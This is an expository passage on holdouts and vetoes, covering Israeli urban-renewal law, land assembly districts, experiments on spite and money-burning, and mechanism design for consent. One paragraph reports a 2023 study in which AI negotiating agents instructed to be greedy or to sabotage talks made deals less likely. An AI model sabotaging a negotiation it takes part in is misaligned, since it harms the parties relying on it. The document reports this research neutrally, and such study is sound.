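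If a sufficient majority agrees and a court finds that an owner is refusing unreasonably, the court can make the owner pay the neighbours for what they lost when the project failed, or it can approve the project and appoint a lawyer or accountant to sign for the owner. The same applies to an owner who agrees only on unreasonable conditions. Both options appear in a translated judgment, Afik & Co.'s *Civil Case (Center) 63837-03-22 Aharon Itzkowitz v. Tal Mordechai Naveh* (2025). The judgment calls the difficulty the "extortion problem", though most such owners are probably holdouts rather than extortionists.

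In 2021 the Israeli parliament lowered the required majority from about four-fifths of the owners to about two-thirds, according to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande. The firm lists several legitimate reasons to refuse, including that the developer has not offered adequate security, that the owner has special personal circumstances, and that the temporary housing is unsuitable for a disabled member of the household.

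If 30 owners would each gain $150,000 and one of them stops the project, that person could owe the other 29 a total of $4.35 million in damages. Few people could pay this, so the damages serve more to pressure owners into signing than to let them buy the right to refuse. In a leading case from 2014, the Supreme Court let an owner cancel a huge debt to her neighbours by signing, as Mondaq's *Methods of Handling Insubordinate Landlords* explains. The court also held that the neighbours had to prove the project was worthwhile, and that personal circumstances would outweigh the majority's benefit only in rare cases.

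The 2025 judgment, about a project in the city of Lod, shows how a court can test an owner's stated reason for refusing. One of the two defendants objected to the method for choosing new apartments, which gave priority to owners who had signed early when apartments were otherwise equal. The judge found the method reasonable and concluded from the defendant's answers under questioning that this objection was not his real reason for refusing, which a vote could not have revealed. But judging by the case number, the lawsuit was filed in March 2022, so resolving a dispute with two people took over three years.

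Objectors are sometimes right. In a recent case, a developer offered every owner an extra 130 square feet, whatever the size of their old apartment. The court found this unfair to people with larger apartments and ordered a payment of about $38,000 to one of them, according to JNS's *Why a recent Israeli court ruling on urban renewal is less alarming*. Two-thirds of the neighbours might have accepted equal additions, because most of them had nothing to lose.

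A sincere owner who can't give an approved reason is harder to protect. Somebody who just likes the old building, or dreads moving twice, may look unreasonable to a judge, while a clever holdout can ask a lawyer which reasons have worked before. The review is best at catching holdouts who demand something specific, such as a bigger apartment than everyone else's, because the demand is evidence against them.

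Israel has a similar dispute over combining votes. Large projects cover several buildings, and sometimes most of the owners in one of them refuse. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Israel Bar Association's urban renewal committee has proposed allowing lawsuits against a whole "recalcitrant building" if two-thirds of the residents in the other buildings have signed and the local authority supports the plan. The committee thinks such owners exploit their position to make unreasonable demands. Some probably do, but a majority within one building could become a minority just because the project's boundary includes five buildings instead of one.

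### Land assembly districts

Singapore's rules apply to people who already share a building. *Land Assembly Districts* (Heller and Hills, 2008) proposes a similar structure for neighbours in separate houses, as an alternative to eminent domain. When a city or developer wanted to combine the plots in a neighbourhood, the owners would form a district and vote on whether to sell. If a majority refused, the project would end, and the city couldn't use eminent domain to take the land for it. If a majority accepted, everyone's land would be transferred, and the owners would divide the price according to the value of their plots. An owner could opt out and instead receive the ordinary compensation for a compulsory purchase.

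Letting a large majority of owners bind the rest would give them all a share of the surplus, which eminent domain usually denies them. If ten plots are worth $100,000 each to their owners and $20 million together to a hotel developer, a court would award each owner about $100,000. If the owners formed a district that settled for half of the $19 million surplus, they would get $10.5 million, or $1.05 million each. No single owner could demand more than the rest, and the developer would have only one seller to deal with.

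The main criticism is that a vote counts how many owners gain, not how much they gain or lose. Suppose six of ten owners would sell for $110,000 each and four for $300,000, so the land is worth $1.86 million to them. A developer who could make $1.6 million from it offers $1.5 million. Each owner would get $150,000, so the six vote yes and the sale goes through, although the land is worth more to the owners than to the developer. A vote can also block a worthwhile sale. If six owners want $160,000 each and four want $100,000, the same offer fails by six votes to four, although it exceeds the $1.36 million that the land is worth to them. A higher threshold prevents more bad sales but also blocks more good ones.

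Merrill came to a similar view about votes by property owners in general. *Direct Voting by Property Owners* argues that these votes work best when the stakes are high and about the same for everybody, which reduces the risk that a majority will abuse a minority or that a minority will capture the process. A street of similar houses may meet these conditions if similar families live in them, but probably doesn't if half the owners are landlords and the other half have lived there for 40 years.

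A district can also create a new holdout. The developer no longer has to deal with ten separate owners, but the ten now bargain as a monopoly, and the two sides may fail to agree on a price even when a sale would leave both much better off. Somebody still has to decide where a district's boundaries lie and when a city may use eminent domain without asking the district. Those decisions would probably end up in the courts that Heller and Hills hoped to avoid.

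A district might not have saved the homes in Fort Trumbull. Most of the owners there sold to the development corporation, and nine refused. Some who sold may have done so because they expected the city to take their land anyway, and might have voted against the project if they could have stopped it. But if most of the sellers were content to leave, Wilhelmina Dery would still have lost the house she was born in, through her neighbours' votes rather than the city's.

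## Experiments and surveys on holding out and on spite

In a laboratory, experimenters can tell a strategic holdout from a sincere objector, because they decide what each imaginary plot is worth to its owner. If they tell a seller that her plot is worth $5 to her and she turns down $8, she can't be refusing because she values the plot more than the offer. They can also give people a chance to destroy a stranger's money with no gain to themselves, which is about as close as anyone has come to measuring malice.

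### Bargaining over imaginary plots

A seller who holds out may delay a deal, make it fail, or get a larger share of the surplus. Delay and failure destroy some of the surplus, while a larger share for the seller only moves money from one person to another.

*An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that people who had time to bargain usually reached a deal late rather than not at all. Groups bargained over sales that were worth more together than separately, and had either one period or several in which to agree. With several periods, both sides opened with tougher demands, but nearly every sale eventually went through. These groups got more of the surplus than the single-period groups, even when delay cost them money, probably because people with only one period could not take back a bluff that had gone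 wrong.

Results were worse in *Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012), where holding out reliably caused large losses and people missed trades that would have benefited everyone. Collins and Isaac varied how much people knew and whether the buyer could use contingent contracts, which bind each seller only if the others sign too. These contracts helped, as options do in the hotel example.

The division of the surplus was less predictable. Sellers who held out generally earned more than those who didn't. But in experiments with two sellers and no contingent contracts, any advantage went to the seller who bargained first, and most sellers wanted to go first, whereas in the hotel example the last owner gets the most. Experiments with two sellers, full information and no penalty for delay are a weak test of a theory about ten sellers, but people may not exploit a buyer's sunk costs as ruthlessly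 as the theory assumes.

Winn and McCarter (2017), in *Who's Holding Out?*, tested whether eminent domain would reduce the losses from bargaining over land. With neither eminent domain nor competing plots, participants lost 18.8% of the surplus to delay and failed deals, much of it because buyers offered too little. When buyers could force a sale, participants lost 19.4%. Both sides spent money trying to influence the official price, and buyers took some land that was worth more to its owner than to them. Competition reduced the loss to 11.5% when the buyer could turn to a less valuable substitute plot.

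The size of these losses depends on the costs the experimenters chose, so the results don't show that eminent domain is useless for a real road. They do show that a failed deal is poor evidence of a greedy seller. A rule that punished everyone who refused would have punished many people for turning down a bad offer.

Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports a newer experiment by Timothy Cason, Alexander Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas. In their version of a contingent contract, owners who agree to sell receive a bonus if the deal collapses because too few others agree, so an owner who refuses gives up the chance of a bonus. They found that this reduced the holdout problem.

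A laboratory test suggests that an anticommons may do more damage than predicted by Buchanan and Yoon's mathematics, which treats it as the mirror image of a commons. *From 'Tragedy' to 'Disaster'* (Parisi, Vanneste and colleagues, 2006) compared an anticommons with an equivalent commons and found that people behaved more opportunistically when they held rights to exclude. In a second study, the anticommons also carried a greater risk of underuse than the commons.

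### Voting by unanimity

Economists have also tested unanimity with public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. In *An Experimental Analysis of Unanimity in Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, Banks, Plott and Porter (1986) compared simple contributions with a kind of auction, each with and without a final vote in which a single no cancelled the project. The auction did better than simple contributions, and the unanimity vote made both less efficient.

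A veto ought to let people contribute generously without subsidising freeloaders, because they can cancel the project if the others give too little. In a later experiment with a similar vote, people did contribute more under unanimity than under majority rule, but they also rejected too many projects, which offset much of the benefit.

In *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* (2012), Glassmann and Sauermann found that majority rule could leave a group better off overall than unanimity. They presented this as a challenge to the case for unanimity in Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, although that book had already warned of high decision costs.

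The ultimatum game applies a unanimity rule to two people, the smallest possible group. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. When Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled many such experiments in 2004, the average offer was about 40% of the money, and people refused about 16% of offers. Someone who refuses $2 out of $10 pays $2 to take $8 away from the proposer, usually out of anger at the offer.

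The true willingness to refuse is higher than 16%. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, point out that proposers normally offer enough to avoid a refusal. The game therefore does not measure how many people would have refused a worse offer.

Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a related test with AI agents in 2023. Six agents with secret priorities negotiated over a building project, and a deal needed at least five votes, including those of two agents with a veto. When the researchers told one agent to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, the agents reached deals less often. Since the saboteur was following instructions, the test measured how much harm one hostile agent could do, but not how often an agent would turn hostile by itself.

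### Paying to burn other people's money

Someone who refuses an insulting offer has a grievance. Economists use money-burning experiments to test whether people will harm others without one. Participants in these experiments can reduce each other's earnings but gain nothing by doing so.

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports one of the first experiments on this question, with 116 people at Warwick University in England. Participants sat in groups of four and won money by betting. The experimenters gave two members of each group bigger stakes and a bonus, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end of the betting, the favoured pair had about £11 each and the others about £6. Each participant could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of 2p to 25p per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

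More than 60% of participants paid to destroy something, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings. The figure was about the same among the 106 people who clearly understood the rules, so confusion doesn't explain the result.

Much of this destruction came from resentment of unfairness. People destroyed the most money from the richest members of their group. Those without the bonus also targeted money that rich members had been given rather than money they had won. Those with the bonus seem instead to have burned others' money because they expected the others to burn theirs anyway.

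The amount destroyed hardly changed as the price rose from 2p to 10p for each pound burned. It fell noticeably only at 25p, though Zizzo and Oswald had expected that price to end nearly all the burning. If Vera would gain 10 from a clean lake and her neighbours would gain 90, her refusal costs her about 11p for each pound it takes from them, which is well within the range that Zizzo and Oswald's participants were willing to pay.

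### Envy, fear or pleasure

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) designed a game without the unfairness. Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands worked in fixed pairs and had the same expected pay. They rated magazine advertisements for about a euro each. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's pay, at no cost or benefit to themselves.

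Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see what had happened. In another version, chance also destroyed a random amount, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student was to blame. Students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions in that version.

Students who had earned little in a round did not destroy more, which counts against envy as a motive. In the version with random losses, those who had just lost a lot did not destroy more in response, which counts against revenge. But with only 20 pairs in total, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also did not rule out what Abbink and Sadrieh call "pre-emptive retaliation", in which people who wish nobody harm destroy money because they expect their partner to do the same.

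In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), participants chose once whether to pay to destroy another participant's money. Destroying five units cost one, according to a review of this research, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026). When the money might have been destroyed by chance anyway, 25.8% of participants paid to destroy it, compared with 10% when there was no such risk.

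Of the people who destroyed money in the version with chance losses, 56.3% expected the other person to do the same to them. The 43.7% who did not made up about 11% of all participants (0.437 × 25.8%). In the open version, the equivalent figure is about 1.4%. These are rough estimates of how many people enjoy doing harm, since some of those who expected an attack might have attacked anyway.

A cleaner way to rule out fear is to let only one of the two people do any damage. Jeon and Mago describe several experiments of this kind:

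- In a 2014 game by Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's savings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did.
- Simunovic and colleagues found in 2013 that about half of participants struck when either side could, but only 4% when the other side was helpless. Most of those who had struck out of fear chose a purely defensive option when they had one.
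- Kessler and colleagues found a rate of 15.5% in 2012, even though the other person could do nothing.
- Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 11% among Americans who could reduce a stranger's pay online at no cost to themselves.

Fear therefore accounts for much of the destruction in these games, and perhaps nearly all of it in some. The share of people who destroy for other reasons ranges from zero to about 15%. If each person can block benefits to the others, fear may also lead to vetoes, because someone who expects a neighbour to veto their project has a reason to veto the neighbour's first.

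Even the remaining 11% or so may not all be malicious. Some students may destroy money because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. Jeon and Mago report that people destroyed less when they had another activity, and almost nothing when the experimenters described the money as the group's common property. In another experiment, 22% of participants destroyed money, but nobody did after hugging first. People who would refuse to let a stranger live longer are presumably harder to win over.

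### Cover from a crowd

*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people on how they behave when they can hide among others. The participants included 795 Slovak university students, who could pay a little to reduce a stranger's reward. Only 4% did so when deciding alone. The rate rose to 13% when students were in anonymous groups of three and a random draw decided whose choice would count, without anyone learning whose it was. It was 7% when group members could see each other's choices, and 2% when they had to talk and reach a joint decision.

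The low rate after discussion is encouraging, but it depends on the decision rule as well as the people. If 4% of people would destroy the money when deciding alone, and any one member of a group of three could destroy it for everyone, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%.

The researchers found the same effect of group cover in a representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. When they added an option to be kind, in a further sample of 3,349 adults, fewer people chose to do harm. This suggests people seem more destructive than they are in games where they can only destroy or do nothing.

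The pooled evidence on anonymity is less clear. Karakostas and colleagues combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants from 38 countries. People destroyed something in 29% of decisions overall, ranging from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games about feuds. They destroyed less often when other participants could see them, but this estimate relies on only four groups of results. Being visible to the victim made no clear difference. Anonymity probably does matter, because experiments that randomly assign people to open or hidden choices are better evidence than comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways.

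In the money-burning studies, people destroyed money about 6 percentage points less often when they had to pay to do it. This comparison is crude because it treats every price above zero alike. People also destroyed money about 9 points less often when everyone had earned it under fair rules. Artificial surroundings are unlikely to explain the results, since there was more destruction in experiments outside the laboratory than in those inside it. A bias toward publishing shocking results is also unlikely to explain them, since published studies found no more destruction than unpublished ones.

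A secret veto shared by billions of people would give them even more cover than these experiments gave participants. Nobody could trace a refusal to the person who made it. Since somebody else would probably refuse anyway, each person could tell themselves that their own refusal changed nothing, much as participants could when they knew that chance might destroy the money.

Hostility also changes with circumstances. Jeon and Mago describe a study of Namibian herders in which 40% of those from poor grazing land destroyed money, compared with 23% of those from better land. Almås and colleagues found in 2025 that people made more destructive choices in extreme heat. In the study by Chowdhury and colleagues, both Republicans and Democrats destroyed more when they learned the other person's politics. A count of spiteful people taken in a peaceful year could therefore greatly underestimate their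 number during a war or a bitter election.

### Asking people whether they want chaos

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments can. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed questions to measure what they call the "Need for Chaos". In an early version of their research in 2018, 24% of American respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 40% agreed that they could not help thinking "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions.

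In 2021 Arceneaux and colleagues analysed large surveys from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. They found that some people who score highly want to clear away a bad society and build a better one, while others seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Someone who would like to see parliament collapse may still be happy for other people's illnesses to be cured, so we can't conclude that a quarter of Americans are malicious.

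Some respondents also answer carelessly or as a joke. The Pew Research Center once asked people in an online poll whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said yes. The true share is practically zero. False answers at that rate could hide any trait that only one person in a thousand has.

In a 2022 paper on American support for political violence, Sean Westwood and colleagues showed how large the resulting error can be. The median of earlier estimates was 18.5%, but they got a median of 2.9% by asking about specific acts and accounting for inattentive respondents. The same correction can't simply be applied to the chaos questions, but their headline figures probably need a large one. The opposite error is also possible, since someone who truly wants everyone to suffer may hide it from a pollster.

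### From a few thousand participants to everyone

If 11% of the world's population would destroy a stranger's small payment for fun, that is about 900 million people. Most of them would presumably not give up a cure for their own illness to deny it to others. A veto does far more harm to others than to the person who uses it, because it can deprive billions of people. But that person also gives up their own share, which could be worth far more than anything an experimenter can offer.

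Higher stakes seem to make people more reluctant to refuse. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues published results from an ultimatum game played in villages in north-east India, where the largest sums were worth many months of local wages. Refusals became much rarer as the stakes rose. In the group with the largest sums, only one person out of 24 refused, though one refusal would be enough to stop a plan that needed all 24 to agree.

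Averages are especially misleading in experiments on spite, because a low average can hide a few people who always do as much harm as they can. If people destroy 20% of the money on average, everyone might be destroying a fifth of it, or a fifth of the people might be destroying all of it. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Erik Kimbrough and Philipp Reiss gave people repeated chances to harm strangers at no cost to themselves and without the victims knowing. Most people either did no harm or did as much as they could, and most were consistent from one chance to the next.

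If only one person in a million would use a veto out of malice, that would still be about 8,000 people worldwide. A random sample of 24,086 people, the total across Karakostas and colleagues' studies, would have about a 2% chance of including even one of them.

A perfect experiment would have the same difficulty. If it offered a real veto to n randomly chosen people, and the true rate of refusal were p, the chance that none of them refused would be about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Ruling out a rate of p with the usual 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/p people with no refusals.

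| Rate of malicious refusal | People worldwide | Participants needed to rule it out, if none refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 3 billion |

A refusal rate of one in 12 billion would give an even chance of universal consent. Ruling out any higher rate would take 36 billion participants, more than four times the number of people alive.

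## Mechanisms that put a price on refusing

Outside the laboratory, usually only the owner knows what a plot is worth to her. Economists have therefore looked for sets of rules, called mechanisms, that give people a reason to be honest about these values, mostly by charging them for refusals that impose large losses on others. They have also proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, no mechanism, even one for just two people, can leave everyone free to refuse, run without outside money and still let every worthwhile deal through.

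### Two people and one plot

Suppose an owner and a buyer each value a plot of land at between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only their own valuation. They should trade whenever the buyer's is higher, but the owner gains by overstating hers and the buyer by understating his.

Under one simple set of rules, the buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both play as well as they can, the seller asks for $25,000 plus two-thirds of what the plot is worth to her, and the buyer offers $8,333 plus two-thirds of what it is worth to him. They therefore trade only when the plot is worth at least $25,000 more to him than to her. If it is worth $50,000 to her and $70,000 to him, she asks for $58,333, he offers $55,000, and they miss a gain of $20,000.

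Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no other rules would do better on average. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair lose only about 16% of the possible gains. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute an average of $16,667 per pair, which equals the entire average gain from trading.

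The theorem assumes that the two ranges overlap, that every value within them is possible, that the two figures are independent, that both people can walk away, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have. It can fail if the ranges have gaps. If the plot is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption about the value of an extra dollar and found that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

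### Why large groups do worse

Now suppose a company wants to open a factory that would earn it $80 per resident of the town. The smoke would do $100 of harm to some residents and none to the others, and each resident is equally likely to be in either group. The harm averages $50 per resident, so the factory is worth building. But each resident has a veto, and only they know whether the smoke would harm them.

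The company has to pay $100 to everyone who would be harmed. Other residents can claim the same $100 by lying. The only thing that might stop them is the risk that one more claim will make the factory too expensive, in which case they get nothing. That risk is real in a village of ten but negligible in a city of a million. So nearly everybody claims $100, and the company has only $80 per head to pay them.

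To put this more exactly, let H be the chance that the factory opens if a particular resident claims to be harmed, and L the chance if she doesn't. A harmed resident must expect at least 100H in payments, or she will refuse. An unharmed resident could get the same payments by lying, so the company has to let her expect at least 100H as well. The company expects to earn 80 × (H + L)/2 per resident. It can cover the payments only if

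100H ≤ 80 × (H + L)/2, which means H ≤ (2/3)L.

One claim of harm must therefore cut the factory's chance of opening by at least a third. In a group of n people, one person's claim can change that chance by at most about 0.8/√n on average, so the factory's overall chance of opening is at most about 2/√n.

| Residents | Most that one claim can change the chance of opening, on average | Highest possible chance that the factory opens |
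|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percentage points | 62% |
| 100 | 8 points | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 2% |
| 1 million | 0.08 points | 0.2% |
| 8.2 billion | 0.0009 points | 0.002% |

These limits hold for any voluntary scheme that pays for itself. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, reached this kind of result for pollution, and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved it for yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. The calculation above adapts a shorter proof from Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*.

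Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, sets out a version for projects that the group has to pay for, such as a dam. The chance that the project goes ahead falls toward zero as the group grows if:

- each person knows only their own valuation, and the valuations are independent and lie within fixed limits;
- people care only about the project's effect on themselves and about money, and they value every dollar equally;
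- anyone who expects to lose can refuse, after learning their own valuation;
- no money comes from outside;
- the cost per person does not shrink toward zero as the group grows;
- the project would not be worth its cost if everybody turned out to have the lowest possible valuation;
- nobody can be shut out of the benefits.

In the factory example, compensation takes the place of the dam's cost.

The damage comes from combining a large group with a veto. In a large town without a veto, a vote with the right threshold would come close to the best decision, though it would leave some people worse off. If everyone has a veto, the group may fail to agree even when all its members are perfectly honest. In Kominers and Weyl's *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, each of 100 owners has a 95% chance of accepting a generous offer, but the chance that all of them accept is only about 0.6%.

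### When the theorem doesn't apply

A large group can pay for a project if it costs the same however many people benefit. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig 2003) shows that the outcome approaches the ideal one as the group grows, as long as there is a limit to how much of the good people could sensibly want. Going from 100 people to 10,000 cuts each person's share of the cost to a hundredth but cuts their influence on the decision only to about a tenth, which is still enough to make them pay. This doesn't help with a factory that has to compensate every new neighbour, because its total cost rises with the number of people.

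It also helps if people who don't pay can be kept out. Suppose a park is worth between $0 and $20 to each resident and costs $4 per resident to build. If the park is open to all, a large town will almost never manage to fund it voluntarily. With a fence and an entry fee of $5.53, about 72% of residents pay, which just covers the cost. Norman found that a fixed fee like this is close to the best that any voluntary scheme can do in a large group. The other 28% are kept out, even though letting them in would cost nothing. A fee also can't fund goods like clean air, because nobody can be excluded from them.

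The remaining loophole is correlation. If the same wind blows smoke over the whole street, the company can compare each claim with the neighbours' claims and fine people whose claims don't fit. In theory, large enough bets on what the neighbours will say can make lying unprofitable almost for free. The economist Zvika Neeman showed that this tacitly assumes a person's beliefs about the neighbours reveal her own preferences. If two residents expect the same of their neighbours but only one of them has asthma, the company can't use such bets to tell them apart. The company must also be able to fine people. According to *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998), when the company can pay residents but not charge them, the problem looks much as it does without correlation.

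### Paying for the harm a refusal does

Under pivotal payments, also called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments after the economists who developed them, each person does best by reporting honestly, whatever other people do. Everyone reports how much they would gain or lose from a project, and it goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the result pays what everyone else, taken together, loses from the change.

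In the weedy lake example, clearing would be worth 10 to each of Vera's nine neighbours. If Vera, who fishes there, reports that she would lose 5, the total is 85 and the work goes ahead. Nobody pays anything, because no single report changed the result. If she reports a loss of 95, the total is −5 and the weeds stay. Her report stopped the work, so she pays the 90 that her neighbours have lost. That is worth it to her if she really would have lost 95, but if she would have lost only 5, she is paying 90 to save 5. A strategic holdout has nothing to gain, since the mechanism never pays her for refusing.

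However, Vera no longer has a veto that protects her. If the work goes ahead, she loses her fishing without compensation, and if she stops it, she pays 90 to keep what she already had. Designers can make participation voluntary again by paying her instead. To keep her honest, they have to pay her the largest loss she could have reported without stopping the work, which is 90. The neighbours' charges can't fund this payment. Each neighbour is charged the smallest gain they could have reported without stopping the work, which is zero because the other eight together gain far more than Vera loses. An outsider therefore has to provide the 90, even though Vera loses only 5.

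The original version has the opposite problem, because Vera's payment of 90 has to leave the group. If her neighbours shared it, they would exaggerate their gains to make it bigger. In a variant from the 1970s, people pay the harm that a report like theirs would do on average. The group can then keep all the money, but Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that some people expect to be worse off than if they had stayed out. The designers also need to know how likely each valuation is.

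### A veto for the group

Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, give up the individual veto more openly and try to keep as much of its protection as possible. In a concordance mechanism, each owner has a fixed share of any sale, based for example on the assessed value of her plot. A buyer makes one offer for all the land, and the sale goes ahead if the offer is at least the sum of what the owners say their plots are worth. An owner who doesn't want to influence the decision gets her share of any sale and pays nothing. An owner who changes the decision pays for the harm this does to other owners.

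In an example adapted from theirs, a buyer offers Ann and Ben $1,000 for their two plots, to be split equally. Ann's plot is worth $100 to her and Ben's is worth $950 to him. The total is $1,050, more than the offer, so they should not sell. But Ann wants to sell because she would get $500 for a plot worth $100 to her. Without a charge, she could report a value of $0, which would lower the reported total to $950 and force the sale.

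Ann's charge depends on how the result differs from what would have happened if she had gone along with Ben. He values half the land at $950, which suggests $1,900 for the whole, so there would have been no sale. Forcing a sale would cost him $450, which she has to pay. That turns her $400 gain into a $50 loss, so she tells the truth.

Ben loses money either way. If he goes along with Ann, the land sells and he gets $500 for a plot worth $950, a loss of $450. If he tells the truth, he stops the sale and keeps his land, but he has to pay $400, the amount Ann would have gained. When all the shares are equal, as here, the best refund scheme Kominers and Weyl found returns none of this money to the owners.

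In exchange, the owners as a group never have to sell for less than the land's total value to them. An owner who stays out of the decision is also guaranteed at least what the other owners' valuations suggest her plot is worth. This protects her better than a court's estimate of the market price, but the guarantee still rests on an estimate, which leaves out any unusual attachment she has to her home.

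Adding more owners no longer makes a sale harder. In a large group, the differences between owners average out, and nearly every worthwhile sale goes through. But the buyer can then predict the owners' total valuation and offer barely more, so the buyer gets nearly all of the surplus.

Kominers and Weyl also looked for cases where competition could replace some of this coercion. The American government wanted to buy out television stations and resell their frequencies in continuous blocks for mobile phones. If a buyer needs 100 particular stations and each has a 60% chance of agreeing, it has almost no chance of getting them all. If the government can move the stations that refuse to other channels, any 100 out of 199 will do, and it will almost certainly get enough.

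The US government bought out television stations in an auction that ended in 2017, paying about $10 billion to 175 broadcasters and moving nearly a thousand other stations to new channels. A station could refuse to sell and stay on air, but it could not insist on keeping its channel, so refusing gave it very little bargaining power. Investment firms had bought stations before the auction, and the economist Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues estimated that owners of several stations could considerably raise the price of those they sold by keeping others off the market.

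### Naming your own price

In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger suggested that property owners should declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that amount, and have to sell to anyone who offers that much. Declaring a higher value makes a forced sale less likely but raises the tax. In their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed extending this to most kinds of property, with a yearly tax of around 7% and the proceeds shared among everyone.

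Suppose Vera has to post a price at which she will let others clear the lake, and her fishing is worth 5 to her. Each year there is a 10% chance that somebody will want her consent and be willing to pay up to 60 for it. Her expected result for the year, counting both the levy and a possible sale, depends on the levy's rate.

| Price Vera posts | Levy of 1% | Levy of 10% | Levy of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
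| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 (honest) | −0.05 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 60 | +4.9 | −0.5 | −12.5 |

With a 1% levy she holds out for 60, but with a 30% levy she does best to post a price of 0 and risk losing her fishing without payment. At 10% she gains nothing by exaggerating, and any doubt about how much a buyer would pay makes a price of 60 worse for her than an honest one. In general, raising her price by 1 increases what she owes by the levy rate and her expected revenue by the probability of a sale, so the levy encourages honesty only if the two are about equal.

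That is hard to arrange for a veto. Once the neighbours announce that they want to clear the lake and stand to gain 90, they will almost certainly buy at any price below that. Vera can post 89, pay a levy of 8.9 and collect 89. The scheme works against holdouts only if they have to commit to a price before they hear about the project. Unlike pivotal payments, it compensates her for losing her fishing, but she pays the levy every year even if nobody wants to clear the lake.

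The results of real trials fit the table. Starting in the 1950s, Taiwan taxed land on values that owners declared, and the government could buy the land at the declared price. It rarely did, and owners tended to declare too little. In New Zealand, by contrast, the trustees of the large Cheviot estate objected that its tax valuation was too high. The law let the government either accept their lower figure or buy the land at that price, and in 1893 it bought the estate and divided it into farms. Unlike Harberger's proposal, neither scheme let private buyers force a sale.

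### Two liars, a poor widow and a spiteful neighbour

Pivotal payments charge a person only if her report changes the result by itself, so two people can block a project without paying. Suppose Vera and her friend Wim each claim that clearing the lake would cost them 1,000, and the other eight households would gain 80. Either claim would stop the work without the other, so neither person pays. One person could do the same by dividing her property between two false names, a weakness that Kominers and Weyl acknowledge in the version of concordance that uses pivotal payments. Bierbrauer and Hellwig studied large groups and found that requiring a mechanism to withstand such coalitions leads back to voting, which ignores how strongly people feel.

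The designers could instead require people to show that they can afford whatever they claim. Two people with 50 each could then claim at most 100 between them. But a poor widow who would lose her home could claim only what she has in the bank, while a rich neighbour could claim a fortune for the loss of his view. Even without such a rule, she may have to pay to stop a project. Ledyard and Palfrey note that most early theory assumed people could always pay.

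Self-assessment also hurts people with strong attachments. If a house would sell for $200,000 but is worth $500,000 to the woman who was born in it, declaring its full value to her would cost her $35,000 a year at a 7% tax. She could save $21,000 a year by declaring the market price, but then anyone could buy the house for that amount. Posner and Weyl's dividend would help poor people on average, since they own less than an equal share of property, but not someone whose only valuable possession is a home she can't bear to leave.

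One answer to inequality is to give everyone the same amount of artificial money. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used such a system to rank bills they might fund. Each member had 100 tokens, and votes for a bill cost the square of their number, so ten votes for one bill used up the whole budget. Wealth made no difference, and members could show how much they cared about each bill. But tokens that buy nothing else can't compensate anybody for a lost home, and these lawmakers were setting priorities rather than giving up vetoes.

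All of these mechanisms also require people to put a monetary value on what they would lose, and some people can't. A person who would not give up a sacred site for any sum can't post an honest price for it. If she reports an infinite loss, pivotal payments let her stop the project, but she must then pay for what everyone else loses. If the designers cap the loss she can report, they decide for her what the site is worth.

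Malice is the hardest case, because the mechanisms treat the loss it causes like any other. Suppose Vera so resents her neighbours' good fortune that clearing the lake would make her 85 worse off overall. Her nine neighbours each report a gain of 10, so the total is still positive and the work goes ahead. If any one of them had not reported a gain, Vera's loss would have exceeded the remaining gains by 5. Each neighbour therefore changed the result and pays 5, or 45 in all, for the harm that their happiness does to Vera. In the version that compensates losers, she also receives 90. Without her resentment, she would have gained 10 from the clean lake and received no compensation.

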